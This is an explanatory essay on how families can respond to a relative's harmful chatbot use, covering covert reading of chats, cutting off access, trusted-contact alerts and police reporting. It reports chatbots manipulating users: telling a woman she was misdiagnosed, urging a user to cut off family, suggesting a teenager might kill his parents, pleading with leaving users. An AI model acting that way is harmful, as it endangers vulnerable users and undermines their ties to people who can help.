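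Her brother would find that his companion had changed and not know why. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzed about 800 Reddit posts about losing or leaving an AI companion. Users who blamed the company for a change often believed that their real companion was still there, trapped behind the new restrictions, and looked for ways to free it. If her brother already suspected that someone was silencing his chatbot, he would be right. He might also ask the chatbot why it had changed, and it could repeat his sister's instruction.

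Posing as the user has the same problem and adds false messages to the chat log. The sister might type a farewell in her brother's name, or ask the chatbot what he has said about her. If the chatbot later refers to messages he never wrote, that may frighten him badly. A psychiatrist who reads the log to assess his state of mind would be reading her messages along with his. She can delete what she typed, but she may not know what the chatbot has stored.

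Altering someone's data or locking them out can be a more serious crime than reading their chats. In Britain, the maximum sentence for unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer or block access to data is ten years, and someone who acts recklessly, without that intent, can also be convicted. The American law on stored messages also covers people who alter them or prevent their owner from reaching them.

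### Cutting off access

A father who pays for his adult son's subscription may stop paying, as long as he tells his son. This is legal and easy to reverse, but it may achieve little because many chatbots have a free version. The free version of ChatGPT did worst in the psychiatrists' test described earlier, so the son might get worse answers. If the son pays for the plan himself, his father can't lawfully log in and cancel it without permission.

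Whoever holds the broadband contract can usually switch off the internet too. That would also cut the son off from his work, his friends and perhaps his doctor, and he could still reach the chatbot using his phone's mobile data.

Some people get around a block even when they have agreed to stop, and a person who never agreed has much more reason to try. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offered ChatGPT users $80 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and blocked 36 web addresses in their browsers. Of the 263 people in that group who completed the final survey, 49 (19%) used an assistant anyway.

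Deleting the account is the hardest step to undo because the company may permanently erase the chat history, which could have helped a doctor. The family may also lose the son's trust without ending his chatbot use, since he can open a new account the same day.

### What happens when a companion suddenly disappears

Most of the evidence on sudden loss comes from changes companies made. In February 2023, after Italian regulators objected to sexual content that minors could reach, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning its users. Companions that had flirted the day before now said "let's change the subject." About seven weeks later, the company let longtime users return to the old version.

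*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts with language suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Both shares are small, and because upset users had more reason to post, the figures don't measure how many users became ill. In a sample of 100 posts that a program had classified as sad, two of the researchers found 40 that linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

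OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after protests. It retired the model on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In *“Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human”*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and some users wrote that they were grieving or wished they could have said goodbye.

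Lai also found that some people objected to being forced to switch, as well as to the switch itself. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed," 16 (52%) also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the rest. Thirty-one posts are too few to prove much, but a relative who deletes an app can expect an argument about who had the right to do it, as well as grief.

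People can feel this grief even when they know the companion isn't human. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (February 2026), an analysis of 2,428 Reddit posts, Zhu, Coifman and Jin summarize the account of a lonely user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot. After an update made it colder, the user felt rejected and manipulated, despite knowing it was a program, and stopped using it altogether. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a forum for people with AI partners, describes similar mourning after model updates.

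People who chose to leave seem to have managed better. Another user described by Zhu and colleagues gave up AI and social media, began to exercise and see people, and wrote about the progress with some pride. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found more sense of closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves. But one married man who deleted a roleplay app for his family's sake felt "empty" afterward. Choosing to leave may not explain the difference, since people who are able to leave may already have been less dependent or had more support.

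The evidence is mixed on whether a loss should be reversible. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion users to imagine an app update. About half of them read that it had made their companion cold, and these participants expected to mourn less if they could restore the old version (39 points out of 100, against 51). But in the Reddit posts, users who thought they could get their companion back often kept trying. One repeatedly fed saved conversations into new chatbots and described being unable to stop. These users had to improvise, without the button that restored everything in the imagined update. A family that takes away a phone and won't say when it will return it puts the person in a position like theirs.

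None of these studies tested removal by a relative. A company changes the product for everyone at once, so users can mourn together and blame a distant firm. A husband whose wife deletes his account may be the only person who has lost anything, and he lives with the person he blames. But she can sit with him afterward, which no company did. The Reddit studies also capture the people who were most upset and miss anyone who switched to another chatbot without much distress.

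The trial by Zhao and colleagues points the other way but is an even weaker guide. Two weeks without AI made participants slightly less lonely than people who had given it up for one day, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had no significant effect on their emotional state. All 625 participants had volunteered, and 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so we can infer little from them about a woman whose brother has deleted her only confidant.

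### Crises that followed a limit or a loss

Joe Ceccanti had come to believe he had broken math and physics. His wife urged him to stop using ChatGPT, and he tried. Tech Justice Law, a group involved in litigation against OpenAI, alleges that he then had withdrawal symptoms and a psychic break in which he didn't recognize himself or his wife, and that he was committed to a hospital against his will. People close to him have said the crisis came on the third day, and that he later went back to ChatGPT and quit again a few days before he died.

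These are a plaintiff's claims, and the order of events doesn't show that stopping caused the crisis. Ceccanti was already behaving erratically, so his illness might have worsened anyway. He had also agreed to stop, which suggests that consent alone doesn't make stopping safe.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 35-year-old man who was attached to a chatbot, grieved in a delusional way when the service changed, and became aggressive toward his family and the police. In a lawsuit filed in Texas in December 2024, parents alleged that when their 17-year-old son complained about limits on his screen time, a Character.AI chatbot replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents.

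Nobody knows how many families have limited access without trouble, because such families don't make the news or go to court. The cases can't show how likely a crisis is, but they justify a precaution. If someone is deluded or has stopped sleeping, the family should speak to a doctor before cutting off access to the chatbot, and should not leave the person alone for the first few days afterward.

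### The argument over secrecy

The best argument for reading the chats in secret is that people may hide the most dangerous part of their delusions. Tan kept the details of his theory from his friends until he was nearly in the hospital. Soelberg believed that his mother was poisoning him, and she would have had good reason to want to see what ChatGPT was telling him. A relative in that position is also protecting herself, so she can justify reading the chats without claiming that it's for his own good. If she asked first, he might delete them.

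The best argument against secretly monitoring a relative is that whoever does it will look like the enemy if the relative finds out. California Insider's *AI-Induced Delusions Are Driving Some Users to Psych Wards, Suicide* reports that ChatGPT told a relative of Etienne Brisson to cut off his family because only it could understand him. If he had then found spyware on his phone, the chatbot would have seemed right. According to the case report *You're Not Crazy*, the 26-year-old woman who thought she could reach her dead brother later came to believe that ChatGPT was taking over her phone, and secret monitoring would have made a belief like that partly true.

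Someone who secretly reads a loved one's chats is also likely to be found out, because she can do very little with what she learns without revealing how she learned it. If a wife asks her husband about a plan he shared only with the chatbot, he will know that she has read the chats. If she keeps quiet to avoid being found out, reading them has helped nobody.

The argument against reading the chats in secret is stronger in most cases. General worry doesn't justify it, and neither does curiosity about what a spouse says about the marriage. Secret reading becomes defensible when specific signs suggest that someone may soon be badly hurt, asking would be dangerous or has failed, and the answer would change what the relative does next. Even then, one search for one fact is much easier to defend than monitoring software that runs for months.

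### Doing the same things openly

Families can do nearly everything useful in these steps with the person's agreement, which also removes most of the legal risk. A wife can ask her husband to choose one conversation that matters to him and show it to her. He may pick a flattering one, but she will still see how the chatbot talks to him. She should ask what he likes about it before pointing out a mistake, and she shouldn't scroll further than he has offered.

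If he is willing, they can also change the settings together, perhaps by turning the memory off for two weeks or instructing the chatbot to give the strongest objection to his ideas. He should first save a copy of anything he values. Because he took part, he will know what happened to his companion, and he can change the settings back if he dislikes the result.

A time limit works best if he helps set it. A specific rule such as "no chatbot after midnight on work nights" is easier to keep than a promise to use it less, and it protects his sleep. They should agree on when to review the limit and what she may do if he breaks it, such as remind him once. She could accept a limit too, perhaps by also leaving her phone in the kitchen. Some companion chatbots plead with users who try to leave, so it helps to warn him beforehand.

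Someone who wants to stop completely may need stricter rules. One user described by Poonsiriwong and colleagues ruled out going back to the chat, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement, and said that having other people to talk to mattered most. Deleting the app or account worked for some of the self-described addicts studied by Shen and colleagues and failed for others. Writing stories, drawing, playing games or roleplaying with people helped many. A relative can offer company in the hours the chatbot used to fill, which fits Zhang and colleagues' findings on lost time with other people.

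If he refuses all of this, his wife can still set boundaries about her own time and money, ask again later, and watch his sleep and behavior without opening his phone.

### The woman who stopped her medication

The 30-year-old woman with schizophrenia stopped taking her antipsychotic six days ago because a chatbot told her she had been misdiagnosed. Her laptop is on the kitchen table, and her brother knows the password.

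He already knows the most important fact, that she has stopped. He can call her prescriber and describe what he has seen without reading her chats. Rather than read them secretly, he would do better to ask her, "Will you show me what it said about your diagnosis?" If she agrees, they can write down the chatbot's claims and take them to the doctor, who can answer them one by one. They might also add an instruction telling the chatbot not to advise her on medication.

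Deleting her account would not put her back on the drug. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic and going back to ChatGPT, but she had also restarted a stimulant and slept badly while traveling. Her case therefore gives the brother no reason to think that removing the chatbot would be enough.

If the brother added a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to recommend the tablets, his sister might take them, but she would be making a medical decision on advice he had planted. If she found out, she might distrust him, the chatbot and the tablets.

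Reading someone's chats without consent can be justified in an emergency. Suppose a woman hasn't slept for three nights, says a neighbor is going to kill her, and leaves the flat without her phone. Her brother should call the emergency services first. While he waits, he may open her laptop to find out where she has gone, whom she fears and whether she has a plan. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act may protect him if he reasonably believes she can't make the relevant decisions and he is acting in her best interests. American law varies more, but few people would blame him.

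He should stop reading once he has what the police or doctors need, and leave the account alone. Deleting it would destroy evidence and might take away something she depends on when she is least able to cope with losing it. When she is well enough to hear it, he should tell her what he read and why, before she finds out from someone else.

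## Trusted contacts that the user chooses

The brother in the last example had to decide on his own whether to open his sister's laptop, because she had never told him what she would allow him to do if she became ill. People can decide some of this in advance. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name a trusted contact whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide.

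### How the alert works

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user names one adult in the settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role, which they have a week to accept. Once they accept, software scans the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that their contact may be notified and suggests ways to talk to the contact first.

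A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI tries to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious danger, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief email, text or in-app message. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact to check in, but it includes no part of the chats. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

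The clearest difference between this feature and the secret monitoring discussed earlier is that the user is warned. OpenAI promises in its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that if the user gets no warning, no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will go out. A man thinking about suicide therefore knows that his sister may soon call, and he can call her himself.

According to the help page, OpenAI now also sends alerts by WhatsApp. The page describes the trigger as talk of suicide, while the May announcement used the term "self-harm." If the reviewers follow the narrower wording, someone who cuts herself but does not want to die may not set off an alert. The feature also excludes accounts that belong to a company or university.

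A contact named in ChatGPT won't be alerted to what the person tells Replika or any other company's chatbot. Google may soon have its own alerts, but *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that the company appears to be building them for parents, which leaves out adults who want to choose a contact.

### Whether users know about it

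NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) describes a reporter's test of how people learn about the trusted contacts feature. The reporter, an editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a notice about it. A producer who was new to ChatGPT then opened an account. The app asked her to pick a voice but did not mention trusted contacts. When she asked about them, the chatbot replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only after the reporter insisted.

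OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations. It also said adoption had been "good" but gave no figures. A test by a few journalists shows that someone can open an account, ask about the feature directly and get the wrong answer, though it can't show how many users know about the feature.

ChatGPT may suggest naming a trusted contact when a user seems suicidal. That is a bad time to set this up, because no alert can go out until the contact has accepted the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

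Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, tried the setup and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. Her organization had asked people in its support groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, how chatbots could help them more. They already knew how much another person could help in a crisis, and they wanted a way to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

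Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, is less sure about people who have never told anyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and others would be better off without them, so they may not want to name anyone. A trained clinician can help them work out whom to ask, but Lockman doubts that a chatbot can. She still considers the feature another chance to connect people with human support.

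### Why choosing in advance matters

The main moral worry about an outsider interfering is that they replace the other person's judgment with their own. But a man who names his sister as his contact has himself decided who will hear about the danger, what kind of danger it must be, and how much she will learn. She doesn't have to show that his chatbot use is uninformed or involuntary before she calls him, because she is doing what he asked.

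Psychiatric patients have made similar arrangements for decades. In an advance directive, someone who is well writes down what others should do in a later crisis. A self-binding directive also asks doctors to treat the patient even if the patient refuses at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast so he could safely hear the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begged for release.

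*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on what patients think of self-binding. It analyzes a 2017 survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, 77% of whom thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea. Of the 565 who gave a clear reason, 463 (82%) were in favor, and 411 of those said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Supporters were also more likely than opponents to have been detained under mental health law (about 36% compared with 25%).

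These percentages probably overstate support. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Approving of a directive is also much easier than writing one. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but few people have completed one (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

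Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had such a directive, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the patients and professionals thought greater autonomy was the main benefit. One patient had used the directive to rule out a hospital where they knew too many people. Another valued getting help before becoming dangerous enough to qualify for ordinary compulsory treatment. All seven patients had chosen to write a directive, so they were likely to approve of the idea, but their reasons show why someone might see limiting their future choices as a way to keep control.

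### When the later self disagrees

The usual objection is that people change their minds. If a woman writes in March that her brother should step in, and in October tells him to leave her alone, it isn't obvious why he should follow the earlier instruction, since people usually follow the later one.

Some of the people surveyed by Gergel and colleagues made this objection from experience. Among the 65 who rejected self-binding, 26 thought their beliefs during an episode could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic and felt that it moved life forward in important ways. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* adds the legal difficulty that these contracts usually take effect when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

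A person's earlier decision has a stronger claim than their present refusal when they have been ill before, know what the illness does to their judgment, and described this refusal in advance. Most of the people in the survey seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once they had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. That condition suits recurring mania or delusion but fits attachment poorly, because someone who has slowly grown fond of a companion chatbot may have changed their mind as anyone might. If a man asked his friends two years ago never to let him fall for a chatbot, they can remind him of the request, but he is entitled to answer that he was wrong.

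A trusted contact raises a much smaller version of this problem. Nobody forces treatment on the user, who can remove the contact whenever they like. But OpenAI can't take back an alert it has sent, and a user may be furious that a sister received it.

The freedom to remove the contact also makes the protection weakest when the person may need it most. A man who comes to believe that his sister is part of a plot can delete her name in a minute, and a warning that ChatGPT may notify her could look to him like proof. She would at least find out, because ChatGPT notifies contacts whom users remove, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. But a man might also remove his sister simply because he would rather have a friend do it, so she can ask how he is but should not treat the removal as a symptom.

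### The trusted contact at a brokerage firm

American brokerage firms used trusted contacts long before ChatGPT did, mainly to protect older customers from fraud. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees these firms, and its Rule 4512 requires them to make reasonable efforts to get a contact's name for each customer's account. Under Rule 2165, a firm may temporarily hold a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes someone is exploiting the customer.

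FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a firm place a hold on a customer's money only if the customer is 65 or older, or is a younger adult who the firm reasonably believes has an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must notify the trusted contact within two business days, according to Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. Since 2022, FINRA has allowed holds of up to 55 business days if the firm reports the matter to a state authority or a court.

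FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) asked for comments on changes to both rules. According to *FINRA Proposes Increased Protections for Senior Investors and Other Vulnerable Customers*, the changes would raise the longest hold to 145 business days and let firms call the trusted contact an "emergency contact," in the hope that more customers would provide one. Apparently, even firms that are required to ask customers for a contact have trouble getting one.

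Still, asking is the part of the system that OpenAI could copy most easily. It could ask every adult who opens an account to name a trusted contact and let them skip the question, as Wilcox's advice implies. At present, users have to discover the setting on their own.

The brokerage rules also cover people who don't think anything is wrong. A widow sending her savings to a man she met online may insist that he loves her, much as an absorbed user may insist that a chatbot has made a discovery. The firm can act on what seems to be happening to her, whether or not she says she is in distress. By contrast, a chatbot user can lose a job and a marriage to a delusion without writing anything that would trigger OpenAI's alert.

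The hold would be harder to copy. A delayed payment stays in the widow's account, and she can send it later if the firm is wrong. But suspending a distressed man's chatbot account for 55 business days would carry all the risks of a family cutting off his access. Moore & Van Allen report FINRA's statement that firms have used the rule to prevent losses of $10,000 to $200,000. FINRA also encourages firms to try to resolve the matter with the customer before holding any money, unless that would cause more harm. OpenAI similarly warns the user before it alerts anyone.

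### How often an alert would be right

OpenAI has not published how often its alerts are right, but assumed figures can show what their accuracy depends on. Suppose 10 million people have named a contact, which is less than 1% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If 0.15% of them are at serious risk of suicide in a given week, in line with OpenAI's estimate, that is 15,000 people.

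If 15,000 of 10 million users are at risk, software that catches 90% of them correctly flags 13,500. If it also wrongly flags just 0.5% of the other 9,985,000, that adds 49,925 false flags, and only about 21% of all flags are right.

Human review makes alerts much more accurate. If reviewers pass on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, they send 12,150 correct alerts and 2,496 false ones, so 83% of alerts are right. But the software misses 1,500 people at serious risk, and the reviewers wrongly dismiss the flags for another 1,350, so the contacts of these 2,850 people get no alert.

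The same calculation gives much less encouraging results for delusions. OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%, or 7,000 of the 10 million. Delusions are probably harder to detect from text than explicit talk of suicide, so suppose the software catches 70% and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table assumes the reviewers are equally good at both tasks.

| Assumed results for one week | Suicide risk | Delusion |
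|---|---|---|
| People affected | 15,000 | 7,000 |
| Correct flags by the software | 13,500 | 4,900 |
| Wrong flags by the software | 49,925 | 99,930 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 4.7% |
| Correct alerts after review | 12,150 | 4,410 |
| False alerts after review | 2,496 | 4,997 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 83% | 47% |
| Affected people missed | 2,850 | 2,590 |

Even 47% is probably too high. The clinicians who rated the Human Line Project reports often disagreed about delusions, and a reviewer working within an hour can't ask the user's family. If reviewers passed on 80% of the correct delusion flags and 20% of the wrong ones, only about one alert in six would be right.

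Reviewing the flags would also require a large team. The suicide example produces more than 63,000 flags a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 10,600 hours, or the full working week of about 264 people. If as many as 10 million people have enrolled, OpenAI's software probably flags far fewer conversations than this, and may therefore miss more people.

The results also depend on who signs up. If people who have been suicidal before are especially likely to name a contact, as Whiteside's groups suggest, the share at risk could be well above 0.15%. If it were 1%, about 65% of the same software's flags would be correct before any human review.

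A false alert about delusion could do more lasting damage than one about suicide, which usually leads to an awkward phone call. Once told that the person may be delusional, the family may read everything they say as a symptom. This is a good reason for OpenAI to keep the trigger narrow for now, but a narrow trigger leaves most of the families considered here without an alert.

### What the alert leaves out

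The accountant who resigned over a supposed new source of energy would not set off an alert, because he has never mentioned suicide. Neither would a woman who stays up with a companion chatbot until five every morning. Heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* notes that lawsuits against chatbot companies increasingly concern adults, and mentions a father who is suing Google because Gemini allegedly drew his adult son into a delusion. In such a case, an alert triggered by talk of suicide might come very late or not at all.

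The most absorbed people are among the least likely to have named a trusted contact. Most relatives and friends in the Human Line Project reports described someone who had become isolated. A man who has stopped speaking to his brother is unlikely to choose him, and someone who considers the chatbot his only real friend may not think of anyone to name.

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, suggest that a chatbot offer to help users write an advance directive when they start using it for emotional support or philosophical discussion. Users would describe how they behave when a crisis is coming and what they would like the chatbot to do about it. For example, they might ask it to question their ideas more, or to suggest calling a particular friend. The chatbot could also ask how they usually spend time with other people, and use the answers to guard against dependence.

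This is a proposal that Pendse and colleagues did not test. But it would improve on a general detector, because warning signs differ from person to person. One man talks about physics all his life and is well, while another starts only when he is becoming manic. If the second man has recorded this himself, nobody has to infer it from statistics about other people.

Families can do much the same without help from a company. Suppose a man has recovered from an episode in which a chatbot convinced him he had a mission. He and his sister could write down his warning signs, such as sleeping less than four hours for two nights in a row or sending letters to scientists. Next to each sign, he could write what she may do. She might ask to see the latest conversation, call his doctor, or keep his bank card until he has slept.

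He has already been ill once, so a warning sign is much more likely to indicate a real problem in him than in a random user. She can see things that software can't, such as whether his light is still on at four in the morning. An informal note like this gives her no power to force him, and he can tear it up. But if he protests, she can show him what he wrote, which he may find harder to dismiss than her opinion.

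The people van Melle and colleagues interviewed worried that a directive would be impossible to find in a crisis or out of date. He should therefore give his sister a copy of the note, and they could review it together once a year. He should also list what she must not do, because those limits may make him willing to sign. For example, he may not want her to tell their mother or delete anything.

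### Asking to be named

An outsider can't sign up for someone else's alerts, but they can offer to be that person's trusted contact, ideally when nothing is wrong. A brother might say, "I'm setting up a trusted contact on my ChatGPT account. Can I put you down, and would you like to put me down on yours?" Because he asks for the same help he offers, his sister is less likely to feel singled out as a patient.

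She may prefer someone else as her trusted contact. Since the goal is for her to have help, he should be glad if she names a friend, and he should not ask to see her settings. If he keeps pressing until she names him, the arrangement loses most of the moral advantage of being her choice.

OpenAI recommends that the user and her trusted contact talk beforehand about what kind of check-in would help. If she ignores texts, they might agree that he will phone. They should also discuss what he will do if she doesn't answer, such as whether he may use his spare key or call her neighbor. ChatGPT allows only one contact, so they could agree on a second person for him to call if he is abroad. If he silences his phone overnight, he may not see an alert until morning, and both should understand that the feature doesn't replace emergency services.

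### What to do when an alert arrives

A contact who receives an alert should try to reach the person right away. The alert will contain little information. In the sample on its help page, OpenAI tells the contact that it recently detected a conversation in which the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern. It adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the person safe and that the system may be wrong.

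OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises finding a private moment and asking plainly about suicide, for example, "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?" Research has found that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behavior, though many people fear it will plant the idea. If the answer is yes, the contact should stay with the person or keep them on the phone, let them talk, and ask whether they are thinking of doing something today or soon.

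The page also suggests that a contact can open with something general, such as "I have been thinking about you." This may be gentler, but ChatGPT has already told the user that it may notify the contact, so a vague opening could sound like a pretense. It seems better to be honest and say, "I got a message from ChatGPT that worried me. Are you safe right now?"

Some loving responses do harm. OpenAI warns against telling the person that things aren't so bad, acting shocked, or describing how much their death would hurt everyone. The contact should also avoid arguing about the chatbot during the call. A husband who says "I told you that thing was bad for you" shifts the conversation from his wife's safety to whether he was right. He also shouldn't demand to see the chats, because she agreed to an alert that leaves them out.

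If she is safe for now but doesn't want to talk, he can offer to involve someone else she trusts and ask when he may call again. He might also suggest calling a crisis line together. If she has a plan or can't stay safe, he should call emergency services, whether or not she agrees. If he can't reach her, he should try another way, then ask someone nearby to check on her. If he believes she is in immediate danger, he should call emergency services without waiting for a reply.

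Sometimes the alert will be wrong. The user may have been writing a short story or asking about a friend. The contact should still ask the user directly, once, whether they are in danger, because someone in danger may offer the same explanation. If the answer is believable, the contact should accept it. If the contact keeps calling every night for a month, the user will probably remove them as a trusted contact.

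Contacts can also relax too much when no alert comes. In the assumed example, almost one in five people at serious risk went unnoticed, and the alert does not cover what the person says aloud to ChatGPT or types into another chatbot. A contact who notices that a friend has begun giving away possessions should ask about suicide that day.

### When the contact is an abuser

The arrangement assumes that the person named is on the user's side. A controlling husband may insist that his wife name him, or pick up her unlocked phone and enter his own details. Either way, she would appear to have chosen him freely. Some patients have a similar fear about directives. One respondent who rejected self-binding told Gergel and colleagues, "my family are very controlling."

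An alert would give such a husband private information about his wife when she is least able to defend herself. He could punish her for talking about him, or tell a family court that she is unstable. If she knows he might be alerted, she may stop telling the chatbot how she feels, and it may have been the only place she said so. Per Capita's *AI’s Next Safety Test* argues that recent chatbot safeguards focus on the user's own distress and do little for people in danger from someone around them.

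Removing an abusive husband as a trusted contact is also risky for his wife, because ChatGPT will notify him. OpenAI tells contacts that this can happen for different reasons, such as not meeting the age requirement, but a suspicious man is unlikely to believe that. OpenAI could make removals silent, but then a man who is becoming paranoid could remove his sister, and she would still believe that she would hear if he were in danger. A waiting period before removal would help the sister more than a notification does, but it would be even worse for the abused wife.

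Letting users remove a contact without notifying that person seems the better choice. The sister has other ways to learn that her brother is unwell, and she loses only an alert that he no longer wants her to have, whereas the wife could be beaten if a notice went out. Letting users decide during setup whether a removed contact is notified would help people who chose their contact freely, but a man who dictates whom his wife names could also control that setting.

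Rule 2165 partly addresses the same problem for brokerage firms by exempting them from notifying a trusted contact whom they reasonably suspect of exploiting a customer. OpenAI's reviewers could likewise withhold an alert if the conversation shows that the user is afraid of the contact, and ChatGPT could direct her to a domestic violence service instead. But the reviewers would have to notice her fear in the part of the conversation they read, and she may never have named the contact.

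Until OpenAI changes the notice, someone in her position should speak to a domestic violence advocate, preferably on a phone he can't access, before removing him as a trusted contact. Anyone choosing a contact for the first time can lower the risk by considering how that person treated them when they were weak or ill. A friend who has kept a secret for ten years may be a better choice than a spouse.

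## Alerts and restrictions that the user did not choose

A trusted contact helps only people who have named one. For everyone else, a company, a relative or the state has to decide whom to tell or what to restrict, and the user may first learn of the decision from a parent or a police officer. Most of these alerts and restrictions began with teenagers, over whom adults already have authority.

### Alerts to parents

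According to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods. The next month, the company introduced parental controls for users aged 13 to 17.

A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company may then alert the parent if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of a serious self-harm concern, or if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert describes in general terms what the company detected, but parents can't read the conversations.

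Neither trigger covers a delusion or dependence. A parent whose son chats until three in the morning will get more use from quiet hours, a setting that blocks ChatGPT on his account overnight. He can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI will tell his parent. That gives him some say, though a 14-year-old whose parents pay for his phone may not feel free to refuse.

Other companies have given parents summaries. In March 2025, Character.AI began sending a weekly email that listed how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they had said. That November it stopped letting minors hold open-ended chats. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to see which topics their teenagers discussed with its AI characters and its assistant. A weekly summary could show a mother that her daughter spends four hours a day with one character, which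 a self-harm alert would not, but summaries also report on teenagers who are well.

When OpenAI identifies a linked user as 18 or older, it removes the controls, tells both people and stops the alerts. A parent can send a new invitation, which the user can decline. Judgment doesn't suddenly improve at 18, and psychotic illness often begins in the late teens or twenties, so the alerts may stop just when a family most wants them. But the risk was only part of the justification for the alerts. Parents also had a legal duty to look after their child and the authority to make decisions for him, and they lose both when he becomes an adult. Parents worried about the gap can ask their child before he turns 18 whether he would like to name a trusted contact.

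### Reports to the police

Protecting a possible victim isn't paternalism, but a company still has to decide how serious a threat must be before it calls the police. OpenAI uses software to look for conversations about violence, and reviewers then decide whether to ban the account and whether to report the user. In August 2025, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

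In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar without telling the police. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that Van Rootselaar, who was 18, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against the company, says that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police. OpenAI's leaders decided that the account did not meet the company's requirement of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." The company also said that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

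In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described changes at the company. Reviewers can now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which the company found only after the police released her name.

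O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company had begun loosening its criteria several months before the letter, so it had apparently not rechecked the accounts it had already banned. Rechecking them whenever the criteria change would be sensible. The case is weaker evidence about where to set the threshold, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. It does show the limits of a ban, because after banning the first account the company could no longer see activity on it, and Van Rootselaar was still able to use ChatGPT.

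Families may hear nothing when OpenAI bans a user or reports one to the police. Van Rootselaar could have been 17 when OpenAI banned her. Today a parent with a linked account would get an alert about a ban like hers, but an adult's relatives would not. Trusted Contact covers only suicide, so if a man tells ChatGPT that his sister is poisoning him and that he will stop her, OpenAI might report him to the police without warning her, even if she is his trusted contact.

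### What the law requires

American laws on companion chatbots require companies to refer suicidal users to help, but mostly don't involve relatives. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, passed in 2025, bars a company from offering a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for suicidal talk, including a notice that refers the user to a service such as a suicide hotline. The company must also publish the details of the protocol. According to the New York State Senate, that state's companion law, also from 2025, requires companies to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and direct the user to crisis services. Neither state's referral duty includes telling anyone other than the user.

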